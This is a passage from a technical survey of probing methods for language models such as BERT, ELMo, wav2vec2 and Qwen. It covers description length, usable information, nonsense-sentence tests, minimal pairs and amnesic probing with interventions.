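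Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, accuracy on real tags was 97.48 at layer 1 and 97.31 at layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 and 97.48, which reversed the ranking of the layers. The description lengths for the two layers stayed well apart across seeds. Description length also distinguished trained from randomly initialised ELMo layers more clearly than accuracy did.

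Description length and selectivity favour different layers of ELMo. The real tags have a shorter description length with layer 1 (85, against 103 with layer 2), but layer 2 is more selective. Both results can be right, because description length measures how easily a probe can extract the tags by any route, including word identity, while selectivity measures how much of the probe's score exceeds what it could get by memorising words. Part of speech is therefore easier to extract from layer 1, but this does not show that layer 1 represents it more abstractly.

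### The case for the strongest probe

All of these controls treat a powerful probe as a source of error. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train.

Their argument starts from a definition. To ask how much a vector $R$ reveals about a tag $T$ is to ask for their mutual information,

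$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper limit, because no probe can predict better than the vectors allow. With four equally likely tags, $H(T)$ is 2 bits. If a probe needs 0.3 bits per tag on average, the vector contains at least 1.7 bits about it. A better probe that needs 0.2 bits raises this minimum to 1.8. The more accurate probe always gives the closer estimate, whatever its size, and on this definition there is no difference between reading out a property and learning the task.

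The second step is more radical. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computing something from data can never increase the information it contains about something else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$, so they cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, which is very plausible for lists of hundreds of numbers. In principle, then, one could recover the sentence from the vectors, and recovering it is also a computation:

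$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The two ends of this chain of inequalities are equal, so all the terms between them are equal too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text, and an ideal probe would measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

They also objected to control tasks themselves. Words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control task gives every word one label, so the ideal probe for it is a lookup table. Memorising words is also part of knowing a language, so they saw no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it.

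### Where the objection holds

The theorem is sound, and it shows that BERT's vectors can't contain syntactic information that the sentence lacks. But it is too general to guide experiments, because the same reasoning applies to any layer that keeps different inputs distinct, and to a network with random weights. If probes measured mutual information, all of these would get the same score. In practice the scores differ a lot, so probes must measure something else.

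Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 neural-network probes each time. In theory, BERT's vectors can never contain less information than fastText's, because they also determine which word is present. Yet BERT scored lower on parts of speech in six of the eleven languages, by up to 4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish. They attribute this to probes that had too little data to find what the vectors contain. BERT scored higher on dependency labels in every language, but by at most 12% (in English) and by less than 5% in five languages. They conclude that the field needs a precise definition of how easy information is to extract, but they did not attempt one.

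The point about memorisation is fair as a remark about language, but a probe memorises labels from the annotated corpus, and the language model was never trained on those labels. Hewitt and Liang had also noticed that probes with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because they combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, and so misleads less. The accuracies were 97.3 and 97.2, a difference too small to give either side much support.

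Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove the context from a vector so that researchers can measure how much information is lost. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the two kinds of control to be almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. The main disagreement is therefore about how powerful a probe should be.

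### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) supply much of the missing definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message about an enemy's plans. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text contains all the information about those plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but real readers can't use that information until someone decrypts the message.

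They therefore fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any of them can achieve, and the *usable information* is the reduction compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

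Suppose a vector consists of two numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a word is a noun exactly when the two are equal. The vector determines whether the word is a noun, so it contains one bit of Shannon information about the answer. A linear probe cannot extract that bit, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product, a linear probe can read the answer from it. The layer has added no Shannon information, but it has raised the usable information from zero to one bit.

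Processing can therefore create usable information, and the proof that BERT's vectors are no more informative than the sentence does not apply to it. Pimentel and colleagues' result covers the limiting case where $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function and usable information equals ordinary mutual information. In these terms, studies of depth measure where in the network a property becomes readable for a particular kind of probe, and the answer can change with the probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction when it notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

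*Conditional probing* (2021) uses this idea to improve on the lexical baseline. Suppose a probe gets 3.0 bits about the tag from the word alone and 2.9 from a late layer, which has gained information about context but lost some about the word. Subtracting the baseline gives −0.1, which hides the information gained from context. Conditional probing gives the probe both the word and the layer, then compares the result with that of a probe given the word and a block of zeros in place of the layer. If the probe with both inputs gets 3.3 bits, the layer contributes 0.3 bits that the word does not supply. Apart from estimation error, this contribution cannot be negative, because the probe can ignore the layer.

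### Accuracy against complexity

Usable information still depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, which can decide the result. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that both extremes fail. An unlimited probe measures only the information in the sentence. If the simplest possible probe is preferred, one-hot vectors come out best, even though they identify the word and contain nothing else, because word identity is the most useful input for a very simple probe on an easy task like tagging.

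They propose reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's simplicity and its accuracy. They trained many probes of different complexity on each kind of vector and kept those that no other probe beat on both counts, a set called the Pareto frontier. One measure of complexity was how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels in its training data. They also warn that description length still depends on the researcher's choices, because the variational code uses a distribution of weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and a researcher could pick one that favours a particular kind of probe.

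When complexity is measured by the size of the probe's weights, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on part-of-speech labels at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a dictionary of the labels in the training data already gets 86% of English parts of speech and 68% of dependency labels right. They then tested full parsing, where the probe has to find the head of every word, and compared the areas under the frontiers of accuracy against complexity. In English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40, hardly more than random word vectors at 0.39. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, and fell slightly behind only in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27), where the training data has about 3,000 words. The result favours tasks like Hewitt and Manning's, where the probe predicts a whole tree, over tasks where it predicts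 a label.

Belinkov recommends choosing a control that fits the question. If the question is how easy a property is to extract, the result should include the probe's complexity. For sentence-level properties, Belinkov recommends control datasets, which he had used in earlier work with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on examples that all had the same value of a property, which made the property useless for the models' task, and found that probes could sometimes predict it from the vectors anyway. None of the controls on the probe would detect this, because the information is in the vectors even though the model has no reason to use it.

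### Rebuilding the vectors from linguistic features

Even a well-chosen probe leaves two problems. Linguistic properties are correlated, so a probe for part of speech may succeed because the vector identifies the word. Scores on different tasks are also not directly comparable. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech. They could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The higher score does not mean that the speaker is more prominent in the model's vectors, since the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

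Shen and colleagues reversed the direction. Their *encoding probe* takes linguistic features as its input and predicts the model's vector, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. They measure the share of the variation in the vectors that the features fail to explain,

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2,$$

and then remove one group of features, refit the regression and see how much the unexplained share grows.

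Suppose 40% is unexplained with all the features, 45% without grammar, and 55% without the words. The unique contribution is then 5 points for grammar and 15 for the words. Anything the two groups share counts toward neither contribution, because when one group is removed, the other still covers it. Both contributions are shares of the same total, so they can be compared, unlike 94.5% and 70.3%.

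For BERT-base, Shen and colleagues described the words with fastText vectors and the grammar with part of speech, dependency label, depth in the tree, word position and sentence length. Removing either made the reconstruction worse, though removing the words had the larger effect. This is good evidence against the idea that probes find grammar in BERT only by identifying the words. In wav2vec2, sound and acoustic features contributed more than the speaker, although the two accuracy scores might suggest the reverse.

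The method avoids the problem of correlated properties, but only for properties that the researcher includes. If a property is left out, such as a finer grammatical distinction, its effect can still be attributed to an included feature that correlates with it. Words may also explain more of the variation than grammar simply because a fastText vector is a much richer description than a handful of grammatical labels. A property that explains little of the variation can still be present in the representation. After Shen and colleagues retrained wav2vec2 to identify speakers, speech sounds explained almost none of the variation in its top layers, yet an ordinary probe could still identify them with better than trivial accuracy.

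## Probes tested on nonsense sentences and against grammatical behaviour

Anyone who reads the words "chef", "cooks" and "meal", in any order, can guess that "chef" is the subject of "cooks" and "meal" its object. A structural probe could also rely on word meanings in this way, if the vectors contain enough information about them. Control tasks would not reveal this, because they only detect memorised labels. Researchers can instead test the probe on grammatical sentences that make no sense, or check whether the models with the best probe scores also make the best grammatical choices.

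### Sentences made of pseudowords

Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but meaningless. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell used sentences containing words that have no meaning even on their own. They call these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

The test sentences came from the English Web Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus of online text. Pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing, replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs wherever possible. "The chef cooks a meal" might become "The florp drenks a spabe". Words like "the" stay, and the pseudowords have regular English endings, so the parse tree stays the same. A probe that relies only on grammar should do equally well on both versions.

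Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). One, the structural probe, learns to match distances in the tree. The other, the parser, uses the same matrix but learns only to find the links. On Jabberwocky sentences, the parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points. With BERT, the parser still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used context-free word vectors and word positions.

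The structural probe was scored by distance correlation and compared with a baseline that ignores the words. The baseline uses the most common links in training sentences of the same length, so it scores the same on the real and nonsense versions. On the nonsense versions, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a chain that links each word to the next. The percentages are large partly because the leads were small to begin with. BERT's correlation itself fell by only 0.041.

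Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that probes use word meaning to find syntax, so probe scores on ordinary text are poor evidence about syntax alone. They do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The probes had never seen pseudowords in training. A fairer test would also train them on Jabberwocky sentences, but the 1,361 pseudowords were too few for that.

### Real words in nonsensical combinations

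Pseudowords differ from real words in more than meaning. BERT has no vector for "florp" and has to build one from fragments of the word. English speakers also know that "cooks" often takes an object, which is arguably knowledge of grammar, but they have no such knowledge about "drenks". Either difference could lower a probe's score even if the probe made no use of meaning.

Newer models also do worse with pseudowords. *CxMP* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B can work out the part of a sentence's meaning that comes from its grammatical pattern. With pseudowords, the model's scores dropped markedly but stayed slightly above chance. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many of the same neurons matter for normal and Jabberwocky sentences, so the models probably don't treat Jabberwocky sentences as noise.

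In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced content words with other real words from the same treebank rather than with pseudowords, so that "The chef cooks a meal" might become "The theory paints a week". A replacement must have appeared elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same type of link to its head and the same types of links to its own dependents. A verb with an object can therefore be replaced only by another verb that can take one. Language-specific rules fix details such as "a" and "an".

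Annotators judged 78% of the English sentences grammatical, 73% of the German and 87% of the French. For an older method that ignored dependency links, the figures were 36%, 10% and 0%. The English and French samples had fewer than 40 sentences each, but the difference between the two methods is large enough to matter. Some of the sentences in earlier nonsense tests may have been ungrammatical.

Arps and colleagues then trained a linear probe that predicts complete trees, with the direction and type of each link. They used multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual left-to-right model. The table shows the percentage of words for which the probe found the right head, and how many percentage points this fell on nonsense sentences.

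| Language | BERT, normal text | Loss on nonsense | mGPT, normal text | Loss on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

Even on nonsense sentences, the probes scored far higher than baselines that used context-free vectors or networks with random weights. When both the head and the type of link had to be correct, the smallest lead was 15.9 points. mGPT's scores dropped more than BERT's in every language, probably because context matters more when the words themselves are less informative, and mGPT cannot use later words.

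The English sentences come from the same treebank that Maudslay and Cotterell used, so the results can be roughly compared. Arps and colleagues also tested smaller versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and each lost 3.6 points, about a quarter of the average drop with pseudowords. The probes and scoring differ, but the contrast suggests most of that larger drop came from the strangeness of the pseudowords rather than the loss of sensible meaning. These probes evidently do not depend mainly on plausible combinations of words, such as chefs and meals. They may still depend on how individual words usually behave, since "paints" remains a verb that takes objects.

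### Word distance, tree depth and misleading nouns

Nonsense sentences test for only one kind of shortcut. A probe could also link neighbouring words, which is correct for nearly half of the links in English news text. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested for this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, using the structural probe and their own polar probe on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They used the English Web Treebank and 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

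Some test sentences had adverbs between the subject and its verb to vary the distance between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy on this link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell with depth in the syntax tree. For links ten steps below the root in the treebank's sentences, the trained probes did no better than distances between the untransformed vectors.

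Long links and deep links often occur in the same sentences, but in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are the deepest pair in the tree and also the closest together. The probes did better on inner pairs than on outer ones, so distance affected accuracy more than depth did. But in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where every subject is next to its verb, accuracy tended to fall with depth.

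How predictable a word was from the preceding text made little difference. This fits the small losses that Arps and colleagues found when they put familiar words in unexpected places. The result is less informative about pseudowords, which are much stranger than even the most surprising words in ordinary text.

Even a short phrase between the subject and the verb caused serious errors if it contained another noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". Errors were more common when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", presumably because either noun could then be the subject. An ungrammatical verb form made errors even more common. BERT-large, which also uses the words to the right, was somewhat less affected.

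Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several possible causes: the probe's training data consists largely of links between neighbouring words, the model may store syntax in a non-linear form, or the model may represent these sentences badly. Their discussion of matching nouns gives a reason to suspect the probe. Earlier studies found that language models are more confident about the right verb form when a second noun has the same number as the subject, so the noun that misleads the probe can help the model predict the verb.

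### Minimal pairs

To test a model's grammar without a probe, researchers compare the probabilities that it gives to two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. These are *minimal pairs*. One example is "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A left-to-right model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the logarithms add up to a score for the whole sentence:

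$$\log P(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

The model passes if it scores the grammatical version of a sentence higher than the ungrammatical one. For a masked model, researchers compute the score by hiding one token at a time and adding up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The compared sentences must be nearly identical because probability depends on much besides grammar. A grammatical sentence can have a low probability because it is long or contains rare words. These influences are nearly equal for both sentences in a minimal pair, so they mostly cancel out. BLiMP, the most widely used English collection of minimal pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, covering phenomena such as agreement, reflexive pronouns and the placement of question words.

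### Probe scores and grammatical choices in 32 models

If a structural probe measures how well a model represents grammar, models with higher probe scores should do better on minimal pairs. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. They used the structural probe, a variant of it that rotates and rescales the vectors, and a probe that predicts the head of each word. To limit the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's layer-0 vector. They trained the probes on the Penn Treebank, chose the layer with the best treebank score, and then ran the probes on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

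For each probe they fitted a straight line through the 32 models,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the probe's score and $y$ the model's accuracy on the pairs. For the structural probe the slope was 0.133, so a model with a UUAS ten points higher would be expected to do 1.3 points better on BLiMP. Even this weak relation was not statistically significant ($p = 0.117$), and it accounted for only about 5% of the variation between models. For the probe that predicts heads, the slope was zero.

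Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only reflexive pronouns showed a significant relation, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result because of a control probe, which they trained to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. This distance is unrelated to syntax, yet the control probe's score predicted performance on irregular word forms. With so many tests, a few such correlations can arise without any meaningful connection.

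A comparison of 32 models could miss a moderate relation, especially because their BLiMP scores differ little. The tests within individual models are more convincing. For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues identified the link that should matter most, such as the one between subject and verb in agreement. They then checked whether the models chose correctly on the same pairs where the probe found this link. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would. They also compared each model's UUAS on the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they got right.

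Graichen and colleagues see a similar mismatch across the literature, where models' grammatical accuracy clearly varies by phenomenon but the success rate of probing studies hardly does.

The mismatch has several possible explanations. The two tests may measure different things. To predict "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are big", a model must identify "keys" as the subject and as plural. The parse tree shows which word is the subject but not whether it is plural, so a model can encode the tree perfectly and still predict the wrong verb. A model can also predict the right verb without the tree, for example when the nearest noun happens to have the same number as the subject. It may also encode the tree in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or have the necessary information but fail to use it when predicting a word.

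Agarwal and colleagues did not change the models' vectors, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their results do make it hard to justify using a probe's parsing score in place of a behavioural test.

### Three measurements of the same sentences

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tried to distinguish information a model lacks from information it has but doesn't use by having the probe and the model answer the same question. In "John told Mary to leave early", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave early", John is. A model that always picks the nearest noun before "to leave" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. They wrote 48 such sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, with each language split evenly between the "told" and "promised" patterns.

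They measured each model in three ways, always as a choice between the two names. They tested behaviour by asking the model who was understood to leave, or which of two paraphrases fitted the sentence, and comparing the probabilities of the answers. They obtained the output-head readout by applying the model's final prediction step to intermediate layers and taking the best layer. For the probe, they trained linear classifiers on every layer and on five combinations of word vectors, tested each on sentences left out of its training, and again took the best score.

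Averaged over all the sentences, the probe did at least as well as the readout, and the readout at least as well as the model's answers, in all seven main models. The most extreme case was Qwen3-0.6B Instruct on "promised" sentences, where the model answered 0.250 of the questions correctly, the readout scored 0.667 and the probe scored 0.903. The readout also scored 0.667 over all 48 sentences, so its score here may not be specific to the "promised" pattern. A gap remained at 14 billion parameters, where Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the right paraphrase for 0.583 of the "promised" sentences and the best probe scored 1.000. The same model chose the right paraphrase for 0.958 of the "told" sentences, in which the nearest noun is the right answer.

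Lu and colleagues conclude that the models contain the right answer but tend to use a shortcut when they produce their output. Tests in their appendices weaken both main examples. The figures in this table, except those for the readout, are for the 24 "promised" sentences.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Qwen3-14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.250 | 0.792 |
| Choice of paraphrase | 0.500 | 0.583 |
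| Choices with both orders averaged | 0.500 and 0.646 | 0.938 and 0.958 |
| Readout, all 48 sentences | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| Probe | 0.903 | 0.986 |
| Probe, verb absent from training | 0.472 | 0.972 |

The last row tests whether the probe had merely learned that verbs such as "promised" go with the first name. It could easily have done so in German, where all eight "promised" sentences use the same verb. When Lu and colleagues kept all sentences with a given verb out of the training data, the accuracy of the small model's probe fell to chance. The small model does answer badly, but its probe gives little evidence that it represents who is to leave. The large model's probe passes the test, even on the German "promised" sentences after training on none with that verb.

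For the large model, the problem is how behaviour was measured. Language models often prefer an option because of its position in a list. When Lu and colleagues presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, the 14-billion-parameter model was right on 94 to 96% of the "promised" sentences, almost as often as its probe. Lu and colleagues rule out option order as the cause of the gap, and their figures support this for the small model. For the large model, though, the order or wording of the options seems to explain most of the gap on paraphrases. A smaller gap remains on the direct question, where the large model got 5 of the 24 sentences wrong.

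Their scoring also favours the order they found, because the probe's score is the best of many attempts, whereas the behavioural score is not. With 40 layers and five combinations of vectors, the larger Qwen model has 200 probes. If 200 independent probes guessed at random on 48 sentences, we would expect the best to get about 70% right. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the real inflation is smaller, and luck can't explain a score near 100%. But it could explain much of the probe's lead in models where the best score was only 0.60 to 0.67. With 48 sentences, the confidence intervals for individual scores are also 0.23 to 0.42 wide.

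### Grammaticality and probability

Even a reliable gap would not always mean that a model fails to use the grammatical information it represents. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake. A longer sentence about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole can be grammatical, though hardly anyone would write it. A model trained to predict text can be expected to assign the first sentence a higher probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use this example to ask whether models represent grammaticality separately from probability.

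They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using only the last token's vector. The training data did not include the kinds of errors that linguists study. They tested the probe on BLiMP and two other English collections, using six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

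The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did, both within minimal pairs and across unrelated sentences. This could have been because ungrammatical sentences also make less sense, so Wang and colleagues added tests in which both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible. The probe did worse than probability on these tests. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, at 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and the collection of sentences. These results make it unlikely that the probe simply measures how probable or plausible a sentence is.

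The probe also worked in languages it had not been trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, a randomly chosen grammatical Swedish sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. Probability still did slightly better on Dutch minimal pairs (86% to 84%), the kind of comparison that suits it best because the two sentences are otherwise so similar.

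Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reached a more mixed result with an even simpler probe and 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences, averaged those of ungrammatical ones, and used the difference as a direction,

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}.$$

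The probe classes a sentence with centred vector $x$ as grammatical if $\theta^\top x > 0$. The direction $\theta$ was calculated from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook. Such a probe has very little capacity to memorise. On BLiMP, it clearly beat a probe with shuffled labels on 13% of the 67 sets in the smallest model and on 94% in Qwen3-14B.

On minimal pairs, this probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in some large ones. The better method also depended on the grammatical phenomenon. Probes therefore do not always have the advantage that Wang and colleagues found. However, Wang and colleagues trained their probe on far more data and could choose the best layer, while Li and Kim always used the last one.

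Li and Kim also tested more directly whether the probe relies on probability. They recalculated the direction using improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would give the wrong answers. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. They also checked the words just before an error. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes", and the probes distinguished the grammatical and ungrammatical versions only from that word onward.

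Probes fitted to one grammatical phenomenon worked on 56% of the tests on grammar, but also on 11% of the tests on properties such as plausibility and truth. Li and Kim conclude that the probes pick up a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, with grammaticality as the larger part.

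## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe finds

Agarwal and colleagues did not change their models' vectors, so they could not test whether the models used the information in them. In an *intervention*, researchers change the vectors partway through the network, run the remaining steps, and measure the effect on the output. If erasing a property does not change the output, the model was probably not using that property at that point, even if a probe could read it well.

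A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a vector has two numbers, one for whether a noun is plural and one for whether the sentence is in the past tense, and the next layer multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 0. A probe can read the tense perfectly, but nothing later in the network depends on it. In a transformer, layers only add to a vector, so information present at layer 0 stays until some layer cancels it. Training does little to remove unused information because it penalises only wrong predictions.

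### Training data in which a property cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created this situation on purpose in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using the control datasets that Belinkov recommends. Their networks learned to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Of about 393,000 training pairs, they kept the 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They also built two other sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

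The networks were recurrent models and simple sums of word vectors. A probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when one recurrent model had been trained only on the past tense, and with 82.9% accuracy when it had been trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would score 50%. For subject number, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%. The probe's test words did not occur in its training data, so it can't have memorised them.

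Much of this information came from the networks' initial GloVe vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 60–64%, but was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. They also trained a network to judge whether two strings start with the same letter, and inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although less well in smaller networks.

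A probe's score therefore need not reflect whether a property is useful. The experiment would be hard to repeat on BERT, because BERT learns by predicting words and nearly every grammatical property helps a little with that. The alternative is to remove the property from a trained model and check whether it performs worse.

### Erasing a property from BERT's vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* using iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) had introduced to remove protected attributes, such as gender, from vectors.

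The first step is to train a linear probe for the property, for example to separate nouns from other words. The probe scores each vector $h$ by multiplying it by the probe's weights $w$. The second step is to subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, with the formula Acevedo and colleagues used to subtract centroids.

If $w = (1,1)$ and $h = (3,1)$, then $w \cdot h = 4$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 2$, so the projected vector is $h' = (3,1) - \frac{4}{2}\,(1,1) = (1,-1)$. The probe's score for $h'$ is 0, as it is for every other vector after the projection, so this probe can no longer recognise nouns. A new probe may still find them along another direction, so the third step is to train a second probe on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with 12 labels, each round removes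 12 directions.

Elazar and colleagues then passed the cleaned vectors from BERT-base's last layer to the output head and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Removing any large part of a vector lowers accuracy, so they ran a control that removed the same number of random directions instead. A drop in accuracy counts as evidence that BERT uses the property only if it is larger than the drop in the control.

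Before any removal, BERT predicts the right word 94% of the time if the word is visible in the input, and 57 to 58% of the time if it is hidden. The table shows how often BERT predicts the right word after removal. There are 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, such as "noun", and 45 fine ones, such as "plural noun". Probe accuracy is measured on visible words.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Visible words | Visible, random control | Hidden words | Hidden, random control |
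|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

For parts of speech, the targeted removal did much more damage than the random one, and the loss was concentrated in small, closed classes of words. Removing coarse tags cut accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on hidden nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". The difference between word classes makes sense because only a few words can fill a gap that needs a determiner, while thousands can fill one that needs a noun.

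The fall from 94% to 7% for dependency labels is weak evidence that the model uses them, because removing random directions did nearly as much damage to visible words and exactly as much to hidden ones. The method had removed 738 directions, some of them overlapping, from vectors of 768 numbers, which leaves little for the output head to use.

Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information from BERT's final layer did not hurt its predictions of visible (unmasked) words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. Removing the boundaries from the middle layers did somewhat hurt predictions of masked words.

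Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was 0.085, close to zero, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation. The scales also differ between properties, because always guessing the most common label gets 86% of entity labels right but only 11% of dependency labels, and removing a property with more labels removes more directions. The phrase boundaries are stronger evidence than the correlation, because a property that a probe can read but whose removal has no effect shows that a high probe score does not imply use.

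### Removing less

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared iterative projection with two gentler methods. Mean projection works without training a probe. For each label, it takes the average vector of the words with that label, subtracts the average vector of all the other words, and removes the resulting direction. It does this once, so it removes only 41 directions for dependency labels, compared with the 779 that iterative projection needed in this rerun. LEACE also works in one step, and its developers proved that a linear probe cannot recover any information about the property afterwards.

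The table shows accuracy on visible words, which was 94.1% before removal. The random control is in brackets.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

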